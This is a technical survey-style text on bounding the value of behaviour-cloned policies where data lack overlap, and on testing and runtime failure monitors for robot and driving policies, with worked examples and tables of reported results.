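Expert recordings contain no samples from the new policy, so the analyst has to calculate where it would go by following the recorded transitions from state to state. This stops working at the first unsupported action. For the cloned driver, the analyst can tell that each step in the centre has a 1 per cent chance of ending in a turn, but the recordings don't show where a turn leads.

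Distance measures don't solve this problem, because the analyst has to think of the edge as a possible state before measuring how far it is from the data. The analyst can still put limits on the reward from the missing drives with the methods in the next section, but can't tell from the recordings whether those drives spend a single step at the edge or end in the ditch.

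## Bounding a policy's value where data are missing

When a policy takes unsupported actions, an analyst can often still work out how high or low its value could be. This approach is called *partial identification*. The sets of compatible rewards above are an example.

### The known part and the unknown part

Take a single decision first. Let m(s, a) be the mean outcome of action a in state s, and call the action supported in that state if μ(a | s) > 0, where μ is again the policy that produced the data. The value of policy π then splits into two parts:

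V(π) = E[Σ_supported π(a | s) × m(s, a)] + E[Σ_unsupported π(a | s) × m(s, a)]

E is the average over states. Standard methods such as importance weighting can estimate the first part. For the second part, the analyst knows how often π would take each unsupported action but not what would happen if it did.

The simplest assumption is that outcomes lie in a known range, from ℓ to u. If the policy π takes unsupported actions with probability p, those actions contribute between pℓ and pu to its value. Adding the contribution from supported actions gives the Manski bounds on the policy's value. Their width is p(u − ℓ), and more data from the same source will not reduce it.

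Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, 10 per cent of the policy's choices are unsupported, and the mean outcome of the other 90 per cent is 1. The policy's value is then at least 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90 and at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.00. Whatever the missing outcomes are, the policy is better than a current practice that achieves 0.85, but it could be better or worse than one that achieves 0.95.

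### Adding smoothness

The lower bound of 0.90 assumes that every unsupported choice ends as badly as possible, even if the data contain good outcomes of the same action in very similar states. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow the range by assuming that the mean outcome of an action changes only gradually between states:

|m(s, a) − m(s′, a)| ≤ L × d(s, s′)

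Here d measures the distance between states, and L is the *smoothness constant*, the most the mean outcome can change per unit of distance. Suppose L is 0.5 per metre, and every unsupported choice is made 0.8 metres from a recorded state where the same action has a mean outcome of 1. The mean outcome of these choices is then at least 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the policy's value is at least 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The upper bound stays at 1.00 because outcomes cannot exceed 1.

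With many recorded states, the lower bound is the solution to an optimisation problem. For each action a, the problem is to choose a possible mean outcome tᵢ for every recorded state sᵢ so as to

minimise (1/n) × Σ π(a | sᵢ) × tᵢ, summed over the states where a is unsupported

subject to |tᵢ − tⱼ| ≤ L × d(sᵢ, sⱼ) for every pair of states, and tᵢ = m̂(sᵢ) wherever a is supported

The function m̂ is a model of the mean outcome fitted to the supported data. This is a *linear programme*, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Such problems usually need a numerical solver, but Khan and colleagues prove that this one has a simple solution. In each unsupported state,

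tᵢ = the largest value of m̂(sⱼ) − L × d(sᵢ, sⱼ), over all supported states sⱼ

If this is below the lowest possible outcome ℓ, then tᵢ = ℓ. The upper bound is likewise the smallest value of m̂(sⱼ) + L × d(sᵢ, sⱼ), capped at u.

The formula compares each unsupported state only with supported ones, because constraints between two unsupported states are redundant. A route through another unsupported state is never shorter than the direct route, so the limit it gives is never tighter. Suppose a supported state has a mean outcome of 1, one unsupported state lies 0.8 metres to its left, and another lies 1.2 metres to its right. With L = 0.5, the supported state limits the right-hand state to at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Going through the left-hand state instead gives a weaker limit of 1 − 0.4 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.4.

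The formula takes on the order of n² operations, compared with n⁵ in the worst case for a general solver. It doesn't work for every set of assumptions. For example, it fails if the analyst assumes both that outcomes change gradually and that they never improve as a patient's risk score rises.

As the data grow, the estimated bounds converge to the tightest ones the assumption allows. However, they depend on the mean outcome at particular points, often near the edge of the data, and this is harder to estimate than an overall average. When each state is described by eight measurements, halving the typical error can take about a thousand times as much data.

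### Tests with known answers

Khan and colleagues tested the method on a standard classification benchmark, the yeast dataset, because they could calculate the true value of any policy on it. Each of the 1,299 cases has eight measurements between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of four classes. An action is a guess at the class, and the outcome is 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The policy being evaluated guessed each class with a probability given by a logistic regression. The policy that produced the data used the same probabilities but never guessed a class whose probability was below 5 per cent.

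The table shows how often the true value fell inside the interval or within 0.01 of it, in per cent, for different sample sizes.

| Smoothness constant | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 59.7 | 78.9 | 85.9 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 64.6 | 82.8 | 89.7 | 96.9 |
| 5 | 70.6 | 86.8 | 93.1 | 98.4 |
| None (Manski bounds) | 75.0 | 90.7 | 95.6 | 99.2 |

Even the Manski bounds missed the true value in a quarter of the smallest samples, although outcomes here certainly lie between 0 and 1. The intervals account for missing overlap but not for sampling error where there are data, so an analyst with a small sample has to add a margin for that error.

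The collapse at L = 1 and L = 2 has a different cause. In larger samples, the fitted model was steeper than the assumed constant somewhere within the supported data. The constraints then contradicted each other, so there was no interval, which counted as a miss. The data can therefore show that a constant is too small, at least for a given fitted model. The good results at L = 5 are weak evidence for smoothness, because at that constant two states that differ by 0.2 in a single measurement put no limits on each other.

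The researchers also compared their interval widths with those of an earlier method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, after reducing each measurement to a yes-or-no value to suit that method. With L = 1, the earlier method's intervals were 43 to 58 per cent wider. At a sample size of 1,000, for example, their average width was 0.0049, compared with 0.0031 for the researchers' own method. The earlier method adds a margin for errors in the fitted model, which helps when choosing a policy safely but makes the evaluation of a single policy less precise.

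A second test used visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009. The site had shown visitors articles at random, and the outcome was whether they clicked. Khan and colleagues considered policies that show random articles to visitors who score above a threshold on one feature, and only the more promising articles to everyone else. They kept the records that a threshold of 0.5 could have produced, then used them to evaluate lower thresholds. Overlap was missing for 16.8 per cent of the records at a threshold of 0.25 and for 4.3 per cent at 0.4.

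The fitted model's predictions alone overestimated the click rate. With L = 1, the smoothness intervals were 73.5 per cent narrower than the Manski bounds at a threshold of 0.25 and 91.5 per cent narrower at 0.4. Because the original data were random, the researchers could also estimate each policy's click rate directly. For the larger values of L they tried, the smoothness intervals consistently overlapped the 95 per cent confidence intervals of these direct estimates.

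### Estimating the limits from the data

Instead of choosing a constant, an analyst can assume that a function is no more extreme outside the data than inside. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, formalise this by assuming that in every direction, the function's smallest and largest slopes occur within the data. In one dimension, for a point x to the right of a recorded point x₀, this gives

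f(x₀) + (smallest slope) × (x − x₀) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + (largest slope) × (x − x₀)

Every recorded point gives such a pair of limits, and the method keeps the tightest ones. It can also use higher derivatives, such as curvature, instead of slopes.

The driver who steers back by one degree for every 10 centimetres off-centre shows how much depends on this assumption. The recordings cover half a metre on each side, and the slope is 1 throughout, so the smallest and largest slopes are equal and both limits at three metres from the centre are 30 degrees. This single value is wrong if the driver never turns the wheel by more than 5 degrees. Under the weaker assumption that the slope lies between −1 and 1, the interval runs from −20 to 30 degrees and contains the steering angles of all three networks that fitted the recordings perfectly.

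Pfister and Bühlmann divide the width of the interval by the typical size of the noise in the data to get an *extrapolation score*. A score above 1 means that the uncertainty from extrapolating exceeds the noise. Unlike plain distance from the data, the score ignores differences that don't affect the outcome. In simulations where only one variable mattered, they ranked test points by each measure, starting with the safest. Prediction errors began to rise sharply about halfway through the distance ranking and about three quarters of the way through the score ranking.

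Pfister and Bühlmann also tested the assumption on real data by withholding whole ranges of it. They predicted the dry mass of a tree's leaves from the area of its crown, and an abalone's age from measurements such as its length. Standard intervals, designed to contain 80 per cent of outcomes, contained too few in some of the withheld ranges. The adjusted intervals avoided this but were somewhat too wide. Analysts can run the same check on their own data, but it tests the assumption only across gaps they created. This is only indirect evidence about the gap of interest, and Pfister and Bühlmann call the assumption uncheckable.

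### Policies that adjust existing treatments

Many policies modify what people already do, for example by cutting each person's exposure to pesticides by 20 per cent. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) extends smoothness bounds to such policies when treatments are continuous. The analyst first chooses a region where the data have adequate overlap. If the policy would move a person outside this region, the method finds the nearest point inside it, called the anchor. The person's mean outcome under the policy then differs from the mean outcome at the anchor by at most L times the distance between the two points.

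Using every point in the region, as Khan and colleagues do, can give a narrower interval. But with a single anchor, the width depends only on L and the distance, and the method can be adapted to give valid confidence intervals. It needs adapting because the nearest points all lie on the region's boundary. With continuous data, the probability that a record falls exactly on the boundary is zero, so no reweighting of the records can estimate the average outcome there. Koo and colleagues solve this by moving the anchors slightly into the region.

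In simulations, the new method's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value at least 95 per cent of the time in every setting the researchers report. Coverage for a standard method that assumes overlap was as low as 60 per cent, and larger samples did not steadily improve it. The new method's coverage fell when the researchers set L too low, to 97 per cent at half the benchmark value and 93 per cent at a quarter of it.

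They then studied 259 mothers in a farming area of California, measuring their exposure to seven classes of pesticide. A policy that reduced all seven in proportion kept at least 97 per cent of cases inside the region covered by the data, even for a 20 per cent reduction. A policy that reduced only one class, neonicotinoids, moved a quarter of cases outside it with a 5 per cent reduction and nearly half with a 20 per cent reduction. Exposures to different pesticides tend to rise and fall together, so changing one alone soon produces combinations that nobody in the data had.

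Under the standard method, every reduction in neonicotinoids was associated with a lower risk of high blood pressure. Koo and colleagues allowed the risk to change by up to 15 percentage points for each standard deviation of distance. Under this assumption, their intervals excluded zero only for reductions below 5 per cent, where the estimated effects were negligible. These intervals lack a full guarantee because the researchers used the whole sample to build the region. When they used separate data to build it, the intervals were 4 to 28 times wider.

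Further assumptions can give a single estimate instead of an interval. Tamano, for instance, uses information from earlier visits. A treatment that doctors never give to patients in a certain condition today may still have been possible given what the doctors knew last month. The method assumes overlap only for that earlier information. It also assumes that, for a given treatment and the same earlier information, the reward model's error doesn't depend on the patient's present condition. If this second assumption is wrong, the estimate is biased, and there is no interval to show how large the bias could be.

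### Sequences of decisions

In a sequence, an unsupported action also puts every later reward in doubt, because the data don't show which state comes next.

The cloned driver described earlier turns in 1 per cent of the steps it begins in the centre. It earns 1 for every step up to and including its first turn. If the expert's recordings are the only evidence, each later reward could be anything from 0 to 1. The expected total over 100 steps is 63.4 if all the later rewards are 0, as for the car that never comes back, and 100 if they are all 1.

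The interval widens quickly as the drive gets longer.

| Horizon | Lowest total | Highest total | Width as a share of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 | 4% |
| 50 | 39.5 | 50 | 21% |
| 100 | 63.4 | 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 86.6 | 200 | 57% |
| 500 | 99.3 | 500 | 80% |

For short drives, the width of the bounds is roughly pH²/2, where p is the probability of an unsupported action at each step and H is the horizon. The width grows with the square of the horizon for the same reason that the loss from compounding error does. The lowest total never exceeds 1/p, which is 100 here, however long the drive.

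Knowing where actions lead can narrow the interval, but it raises the lower bound only if it limits how much reward a turn can lose. If the analyst learns that a turn always takes the car to the edge, each turn loses at least one reward, and the highest total over 100 steps falls from 100 to 99.0. The lowest stays at 63.4, because the car might never return. If a lane-keeping system is also certain to bring the car back to the centre within five steps, each turn loses at most five rewards. The car makes at most one turn per drive on average, so the total is at least 95. The interval shrinks from [63.4, 100] to [95, 99.0] without any recorded turns.

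Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, derive bounds for sequences from two sets of candidate functions. One set, called q, contains candidates for the policy's value function. The other, called w, contains candidates for the ratio between how often the policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data contain it. With s₀ as the starting state and γ as the discount factor, they calculate

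L(w, q) = q(s₀, π) + E_data[w(s, a) × (r + γq(s′, π) − q(s, a))]

where L is now a function and not the smoothness constant, and q(s, π) is the value of q when π chooses the action in state s. If q is the true value function, the term in the inner brackets averages zero for every state-action pair, so L equals the policy's value whatever w is. The largest and smallest results over all the candidates for q therefore bound the policy's value, provided the true function is among them. The analyst can then pick the w that makes each bound tightest. If w is the true ratio instead, L equals the policy's value whatever q is, and similar bounds follow. The interval is therefore valid if either set contains the true function.

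When overlap is missing, the policy visits state-action pairs that the data never contain. The true ratio then doesn't exist, and the interval is valid only if the set of value functions is right. Jiang and Huang study the case where the data fully describe some states and contain nothing about the others, and the candidates for q include every function within the possible range. They show that choosing the policy with the highest lower bound amounts to assuming that an unknown state has no exit and gives the lowest possible reward forever. Choosing the policy with the highest upper bound amounts to assuming that it gives the highest possible reward forever. The car's interval follows from the same two assumptions about what happens after a turn.

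They also tested the interval on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The interval was narrower than one based on an earlier method, but it often missed the true value when the sample was small. Widening it by resampling the data corrected this.

Smoothness can help in sequences as well. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration*, consider every value function that changes by at most η per unit of distance and agrees with all the recorded rewards and transitions. They assume that the environment isn't random. Let ε be the greatest distance from any possible state-action pair to the nearest recorded one, and let G be the largest gap between the upper and lower bounds anywhere. The gap at a recorded pair is at most γG, because its reward is known and only the discounted future is uncertain. Moving from there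 to an unrecorded pair adds at most 2ηε. Therefore

G ≤ γG + 2ηε, which gives G ≤ 2ηε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, each unit of uncertainty from distance can add as much as 100 units to the width. More recordings of the same expert don't bring ε to zero, because they never get closer to the states the expert avoids. The constant η is harder to justify than L, because it limits changes in total future reward. Two positions a few centimetres apart may give almost the same reward now, while only one leads to the ditch.

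### Which smoothness constant?

The main objection to all these bounds is that the data cannot establish the smoothness constant outside the region they cover. The steepest slope within the supported data shows only that the constant is at least that large. A crash barrier just beyond the recorded positions could lower the mean outcome from 1 to 0 within a centimetre, a rate of 100 per metre, and no recording would show it. With a constant that large, the smoothness bounds are no better than the Manski bounds for any state more than a centimetre from the data.

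Distance may also be a poor measure of how similar two situations are. Moving a camera slightly changes almost every pixel, while a child stepping onto a distant crossing changes only a few. Distances between a network's internal features can be worse. If the features don't distinguish the edge of the road from the centre, the bounds will treat outcomes at the edge as known. Khan and colleagues warn that in spaces with many dimensions most points are far apart, which makes the bounds loose. They advise choosing the variables and the distance measure from knowledge of the problem.

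They reply that an analyst should report how the conclusion changes with the constant instead of committing to one value. In the Yahoo study, for example, someone might use the policy with a threshold of 0.3 only if its click rate were at least 4.5 per cent. The bounds guarantee this rate if L is at most 0.5, meaning that a change across the full range of one feature alters the chance of a click by at most 50 percentage points. People who know the site can then discuss whether that limit is plausible.

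The same calculation is easy for the single decision at the start of this section, where the lower bound is 1 − 0.08L until it falls to 0.90.

| Smoothness constant, per metre | Lowest value |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 1.25 or more | 0.90 |

If the policy must achieve at least 0.95, the conclusion holds for any constant up to 0.625 per metre. An engineer who knows of a barrier half a metre beyond the recorded positions can reject the assumption that the constant is that small.

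## Finding failures before deployment

Bounds on a policy's value depend on assumptions about what happens outside the data. Running the policy replaces some of those assumptions with observations, but each kind of test covers only some of the states the policy may reach after deployment.

### Why held-out demonstrations are weak evidence

The most common test measures how well the policy predicts the expert's actions in demonstrations left out of training, without letting the policy act. A high error is a bad sign, but a low error is only weak evidence that the policy will work, because these demonstrations also cover only states the expert visited. Two cloned drivers can get the same score even if one would steer back from the edge of the road and the other would steer into the ditch.

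Testing a policy on held-out expert drives is more useful if developers count the drives that contain any mistake instead of counting individual mistaken steps. Suppose a policy with discrete actions matches a deterministic expert at every step of 300 held-out drives. In a new drive from the same starting states, it will very probably stay on the expert's path the whole way, so how it would act off that path hardly matters. This reasoning fails if the road or the starting position changes, or if the actions are continuous.

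### Changed starting conditions

In a *closed-loop test*, the policy's own actions determine which states it reaches next. The simplest kind starts the policy in conditions missing from the demonstrations, such as different lighting or an object in a new place. This can reveal whether the policy relies on irrelevant features of the training scenes.

Trying every condition on a real robot takes a long time. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, therefore use edited photographs to predict which changes will do the most harm. They take images from the start of ordinary runs and have an image generator change one thing, such as the colour of the background. A second model discards edits that don't match the instruction. The method then measures how far each edited image is from ordinary ones in the policy's own internal features, and flags it if the distance exceeds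 a threshold. The prediction is

success rate under the change ≈ 1 − share of edited images flagged

The threshold is set so that the share of images it does not flag equals the policy's success rate under ordinary conditions. If the policy ordinarily succeeds 65 per cent of the time, the threshold flags 35 per cent of ordinary images. If it then flags 90 per cent of images with some change, the predicted success rate for that change is 10 per cent.

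Majumdar and colleagues checked their predictions in more than 500 trials on a real robot, with two policies and twelve changed conditions. Predicted and real success rates differed by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for the other. It is hard to guess which changes will make a policy fail. For example, a policy cloned from over 3,000 demonstrations succeeded about 65 per cent of the time, and roughly as often when a person stood unusually close to the table, but changing the height of the table cut its success rate to about 10 per cent. The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would do much more harm.

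An average error of 0.19 is small enough to identify the worst conditions but too large to determine whether a policy is ready for use. The method also uses only starting images, so it can't detect failures that begin later, in states the policy reaches through its own mistakes.

### Pushes off the path

To find out whether a policy can recover, testers have to put it in a state the expert didn't visit. A single push to the edge of the road would distinguish the two cloned drivers. The Waymo researchers ran this kind of test with 20 off-centre starts.

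In *Rewind-IL*, Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot on six tasks, such as putting a hammer in a drawer. Policies cloned from 50 demonstrations succeeded in 66.7 per cent of undisturbed runs on average. In a second series, a person interfered with every run, for example by nudging an object or reopening a drawer, until part of the task visibly failed. The person then stopped, and the robot had the rest of the run to recover. Average success fell to 18.3 per cent.

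A test that pushes the system off course to see whether the policy recovers covers only the disturbances that testers think of. Testers also need to check that recovery is possible, for example by letting the expert try from the same position. Otherwise, they may blame the policy for a failure caused by the push.

### Closed-loop simulation

A simulator lets testers disturb a policy hundreds of times without breaking anything, and shows how errors build up over a whole episode. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) built a simulated copy of a robot's workspace from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They ran a cloned policy in it about 500 times for each of two tasks. They moved objects by up to 5 centimetres, turned them by up to 30 degrees and added noise. They also searched for changes that would bring the policy close to failure. About 40 per cent of the runs failed.

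The table compares the policy's success rates in separate tests with displaced objects, in simulation and on the real robot.

| Task | Simulated (200 runs) | Real (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a particular sweet | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Moving an object to a bowl | 23.3% | 20.0% |

The rates are close, but they can't all be exact, since 25 per cent of 50 runs is not a whole number. Rates can also be similar even when the outcomes of individual runs differ. Ahmed and Begum report that the simulator had predicted success for 8 per cent of the real grasp failures. It reproduces the scene's appearance and the robot's joint movements, but not friction or contact forces, which often determine whether a grasp holds.

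A simulator can't reveal problems that involve things its builders left out. Some driving simulators, for example, replay recorded traffic, so the other cars keep to their recorded paths even if the tested car swerves in front of them. These simulators can't show how people would react to a car that behaves strangely.

### Learned world models

A *world model* is a network that predicts what happens next from the current situation and an action. Testers can use one as a simulator without writing down the physics or building a digital version of every object.

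Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025) further trained the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. Given the current images from four cameras and a sequence of planned robot positions, the model generates the images that should follow. The policy chooses its next actions from those images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

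The researchers compared eight versions of a policy in 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the video model and on real robots. Including later tests, they ran more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones, so it is more useful for choosing between policies than for estimating how often one will fail. The real rates are also uncertain, because with 80 runs, a success rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

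Choromanski and colleagues then used an image editor to add things the policies hadn't been trained on, and recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the model predicted that soft toys lying nearby would reduce success the least, a coloured cloth on the table would reduce it more, and having to pick up an unfamiliar object would reduce it the most. Real trials supported this order. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but it was based on only a handful of conditions. The videos also helped to explain the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a banana, which had been in its training data.

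World models are especially useful for tests that would be dangerous in reality. In one edited scene, the simulated robot had to quickly grab a block near a person's hand, and it touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When the researchers repeated both scenes with props, the real robot did the same things.

The video model still makes errors in simulating contact, particularly with small objects, and sometimes an object appears from nowhere. Episodes of eight seconds are too short to show errors that build up slowly. A world model also needs data on what happens off the expert's path. If its robot recordings come mostly from successful runs, they contain few dropped cups, and the model must infer from other videos what happens when a cup is dropped. If it infers this wrongly, it may show the robot succeeding.

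### Supervised physical trials

Real trials with a person ready to intervene are the most expensive test, but they include the friction, delays and sensor noise that simulators get wrong. Each intervention has to count as a failure, or the results will look too good.

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of runs. The probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p with 95 per cent confidence:

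p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit from about 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If testers repeat ten layouts 30 times each, and the policy always succeeds or always fails in a given layout, the 300 runs contain only ten independent observations. The upper limit is then 26 per cent.

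The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. If all 300 runs took place in dry weather and 5 per cent of real use will be in rain, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6 per cent. The Manski bounds follow the same reasoning, with rain as the unsupported part here.

Testing repeatedly until a version passes also weakens the evidence. A policy that fails in 1 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If developers test up to ten versions with that failure rate and release the first to pass, they have about a 40 per cent chance of releasing one.

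A success rate doesn't show whether a robot finished a task slowly or clumsily. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, bound the whole distribution of a cloned policy's performance. The user chooses the confidence level and how tight the bound should be, and the method aims to use as few runs as possible. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result, shows how such bounds work. With 50 runs and 95 per cent confidence, the true share of runs that take longer than a given time is at most about 17 percentage points above the observed share, and this holds for all time limits at once. If 10 per cent of the runs took more than a minute, the true share is at most about 27 per cent. Like the simpler limit on failures, the bound applies only to the environment where the runs took place, so a new environment needs new runs.

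### Calibrating an alarm

No test covers every state, so developers often add a monitor that raises an alarm when a run seems to be going wrong. They set its threshold before release, usually with *conformal prediction*, which uses scores from past runs to limit false alarms.

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) record 19 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and set the alarm threshold at the highest of these 19 values. If a new successful run comes from the same source, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm.

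This limit is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the developers might have recorded. Their set has about a 14 per cent chance (0.9¹⁹) of giving a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 10 per cent.

The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the monitor catches. A monitor that gave every run a random score would satisfy the same 5 per cent limit but catch only about 5 per cent of failures. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, note that a guarantee about catching failures would require data on failures. Even with that data, the guarantee would apply only to failures like the recorded ones.

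### FAIL-Detect

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present FAIL-Detect, a monitor that needs only successful runs. They compared several ways of scoring a run, and logpZO was the most consistent. For this score, a network learns to transform observations from successful runs into normally distributed random noise. In operation, the monitor applies the same transformation to each new observation and calculates the squared length of the result, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations than for familiar ones.

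Scores also rise and fall during successful runs. A constant threshold might raise an alarm at every grasp, or be so high that it misses problems at quieter moments. FAIL-Detect therefore uses a threshold that changes over time:

threshold at time t = μ_t + h_t

Here μ_t is the average score at time t in successful runs, and h_t is a margin. The margins are wide enough that, with at least a chosen probability, the score of a new successful run stays below the threshold for the whole run.

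The researchers tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks, including one where two arms pass a hammer between them. In some runs, they raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through to imitate a bump. They also tested it on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. FAIL-Detect's *balanced accuracy* was about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that pass without an alarm, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The reported figures are averages of the best score in each setting, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

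Monitor thresholds set from ordinary runs worked for the bumped camera in simulation but often failed on the real robot. When the towel started out crumpled or had a new colour, some versions of the monitor flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Developers can account for such a change by setting thresholds from successful runs in the changed setting, but they have to know about the change and collect those runs first.

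### Other signals

Three monitors from 2026 use different signals. TIDE, by Zheng and colleagues, uses the policy's own plans. Many robot policies plan a series of actions at every step, so successive plans overlap. TIDE measures the mean squared difference between the old and new plans over the steps they share. A sudden increase means the policy has changed its plan sharply, which often happens after something unexpected.

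*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) presents FIDeL, a monitor designed to ignore harmless anomalies, such as a fly landing on the table. FIDeL compares each part of the camera image with successful demonstrations at the most similar stage of the task. If enough of the image looks unusual, a vision-language model receives the image, a normal one for comparison and a map of the unusual areas, and judges whether the task is in danger.

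TAIL-Safe estimates which states and actions are safe. It scores whether the target object is in view, whether it looks familiar and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A network combines these into one number h, which is positive when all is well. A second network learns the lowest value that h will reach in the rest of the run:

Q(s, a) = the smaller of h(s, a) and γ × Q(next state, next action)

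Here γ is a discount factor. If Q is negative, the monitor predicts a failure and adjusts the action in the direction that increases Q. Unlike the other monitors, TAIL-Safe learns from failures, which came from the simulated runs described above.

| Monitor | Signal | Failures caught | Passed without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, as tested by Zheng and colleagues | Unfamiliar inputs | 91% | 66% of successful runs |
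| TIDE | Disagreement between successive plans | 92% | 98% of successful runs |
| FIDeL | Unusual image areas, then a judgement of harm | 85.8% | 74.8% of normal observations |
| TAIL-Safe | Lowest safety score expected later | 98.3% | 100% of safe runs |

Only the first two rows come from the same runs, and even that comparison has weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues ran FAIL-Detect with a score other than logpZO, and their detection rates seem to rest on fewer than ten failures per task. TIDE's result also depends heavily on its threshold, which the researchers set so that 0.1 per cent of time steps in successful runs could exceed it. When they allowed 5 per cent, balanced accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.51, which is no better than guessing. Developers who have no recorded failures can't tell which setting works best. TIDE also caught only half the failures in towel folding, because the policy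 often changed its plans even when the task was going well.

FIDeL's rates are for single observations. If the monitor flags a quarter of normal observations, most runs will have at least one false alarm unless it requires several flagged observations in a row before raising an alarm.

With TAIL-Safe's corrections, success on both tasks rose from 20–25 per cent to 100 per cent. By the formula above, 50 real runs without a failure on a task are consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8 per cent. The result also holds only for displacements like those in the simulated training runs. Ahmed and Begum found that predictions became unreliable when objects were more than 5 centimetres or 30 degrees from their usual positions.

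### Unfamiliar successes and familiar failures

Most of these monitors detect unusual situations, whether or not the policy fails in them. A policy can often cope with a new tablecloth, and then an alarm is unnecessary. It is more dangerous to miss a failure in which everything looks normal. The cloned driver in the centre of the road is in a familiar state just before it makes a wrong turn. Rolland and colleagues describe a robot that has to press buttons in a certain order. If it presses them in the wrong order, each image may still look like one from a successful run.

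Checking whether a policy is confident or consistent can miss failures. Ahmed and Begum trained five copies of a policy from different random starting points and used disagreement between them as a warning. Disagreement separated unsafe from safe cases barely better than chance, because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action. A policy can also be consistent while making no progress, like the cloned driving policies that stopped the car and never started again. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) therefore combines a check for inconsistent actions with a separate check on task progress.

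FIPER, a monitor built by Römer and colleagues, tests whether recent observations are unfamiliar and whether the policy's possible actions are unusually spread out. There is a trade-off between requiring both signals for an alarm and accepting either one. The table shows the average results of each rule over five tasks.

| Alarm needs | Failures caught | Successes passed | Average time of alarm, as a share of the longest allowed run |
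|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Either signal | 98% | 18% | 8% |

Even when an alarm required both signals, 16 per cent of successful runs set one off, although the settings were meant to allow between 1 and 10 per cent. The test included runs with changed objects and positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

One way to improve a monitor that predicts failure from a robot policy's internal features is to add runs with extra objects, reworded instructions and other changes to its training and calibration data. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAFECAST*. On a real robot running the π0 policy, the monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. Calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73. With another policy, π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81,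 compared with 0.77 for calling every run a failure.

A monitor tested only on staged failures may look better than it is. Huang and colleagues evaluated their monitor on 320 failed runs of surgical tasks, such as picking up a needle. Using a camera on the robot's wrist, it caught 95.6 per cent of the failures and raised false alarms in 2.5 per cent of successful runs. It caught 98.7 per cent of the failures that the researchers had induced, for example by making the gripper open, but only 87.8 per cent of those that arose naturally. The choice of camera made a bigger difference, since the monitor caught only 46.2 per cent of failures with a fixed camera.

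When failures are rare, most alarms are false even with a good monitor. Suppose a policy fails in 1 per cent of runs and the monitor has the wrist camera's overall detection and false-alarm rates. In 1,000 runs, it will catch about 10 failures and raise about 25 false alarms. Operators who get used to false alarms may respond more slowly to real ones.

### Does the alarm leave time to act?

An alarm is useful only if there is enough time to detect the problem and respond before harm occurs. TAIL-Safe gave an average warning of 410 milliseconds, which can be enough for a slow robot arm that corrects itself automatically. A car at 30 metres per second travels about 12 metres in that time, and a human supervisor would probably not have reacted yet.

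Some monitors react only after the failure has begun. The surgical monitor's average delay was 0.98 seconds. It detected simulated blood on the camera in 0.07 seconds but took 3.4 seconds to react to a needle that had started in an unusual place. In the FAIL-Detect experiments, a competing method needed 1.45 seconds to calculate each score, and its alarms usually came after a successful run would have finished. High accuracy can therefore be misleading, because a failure is easy to recognise once the run is nearly over.

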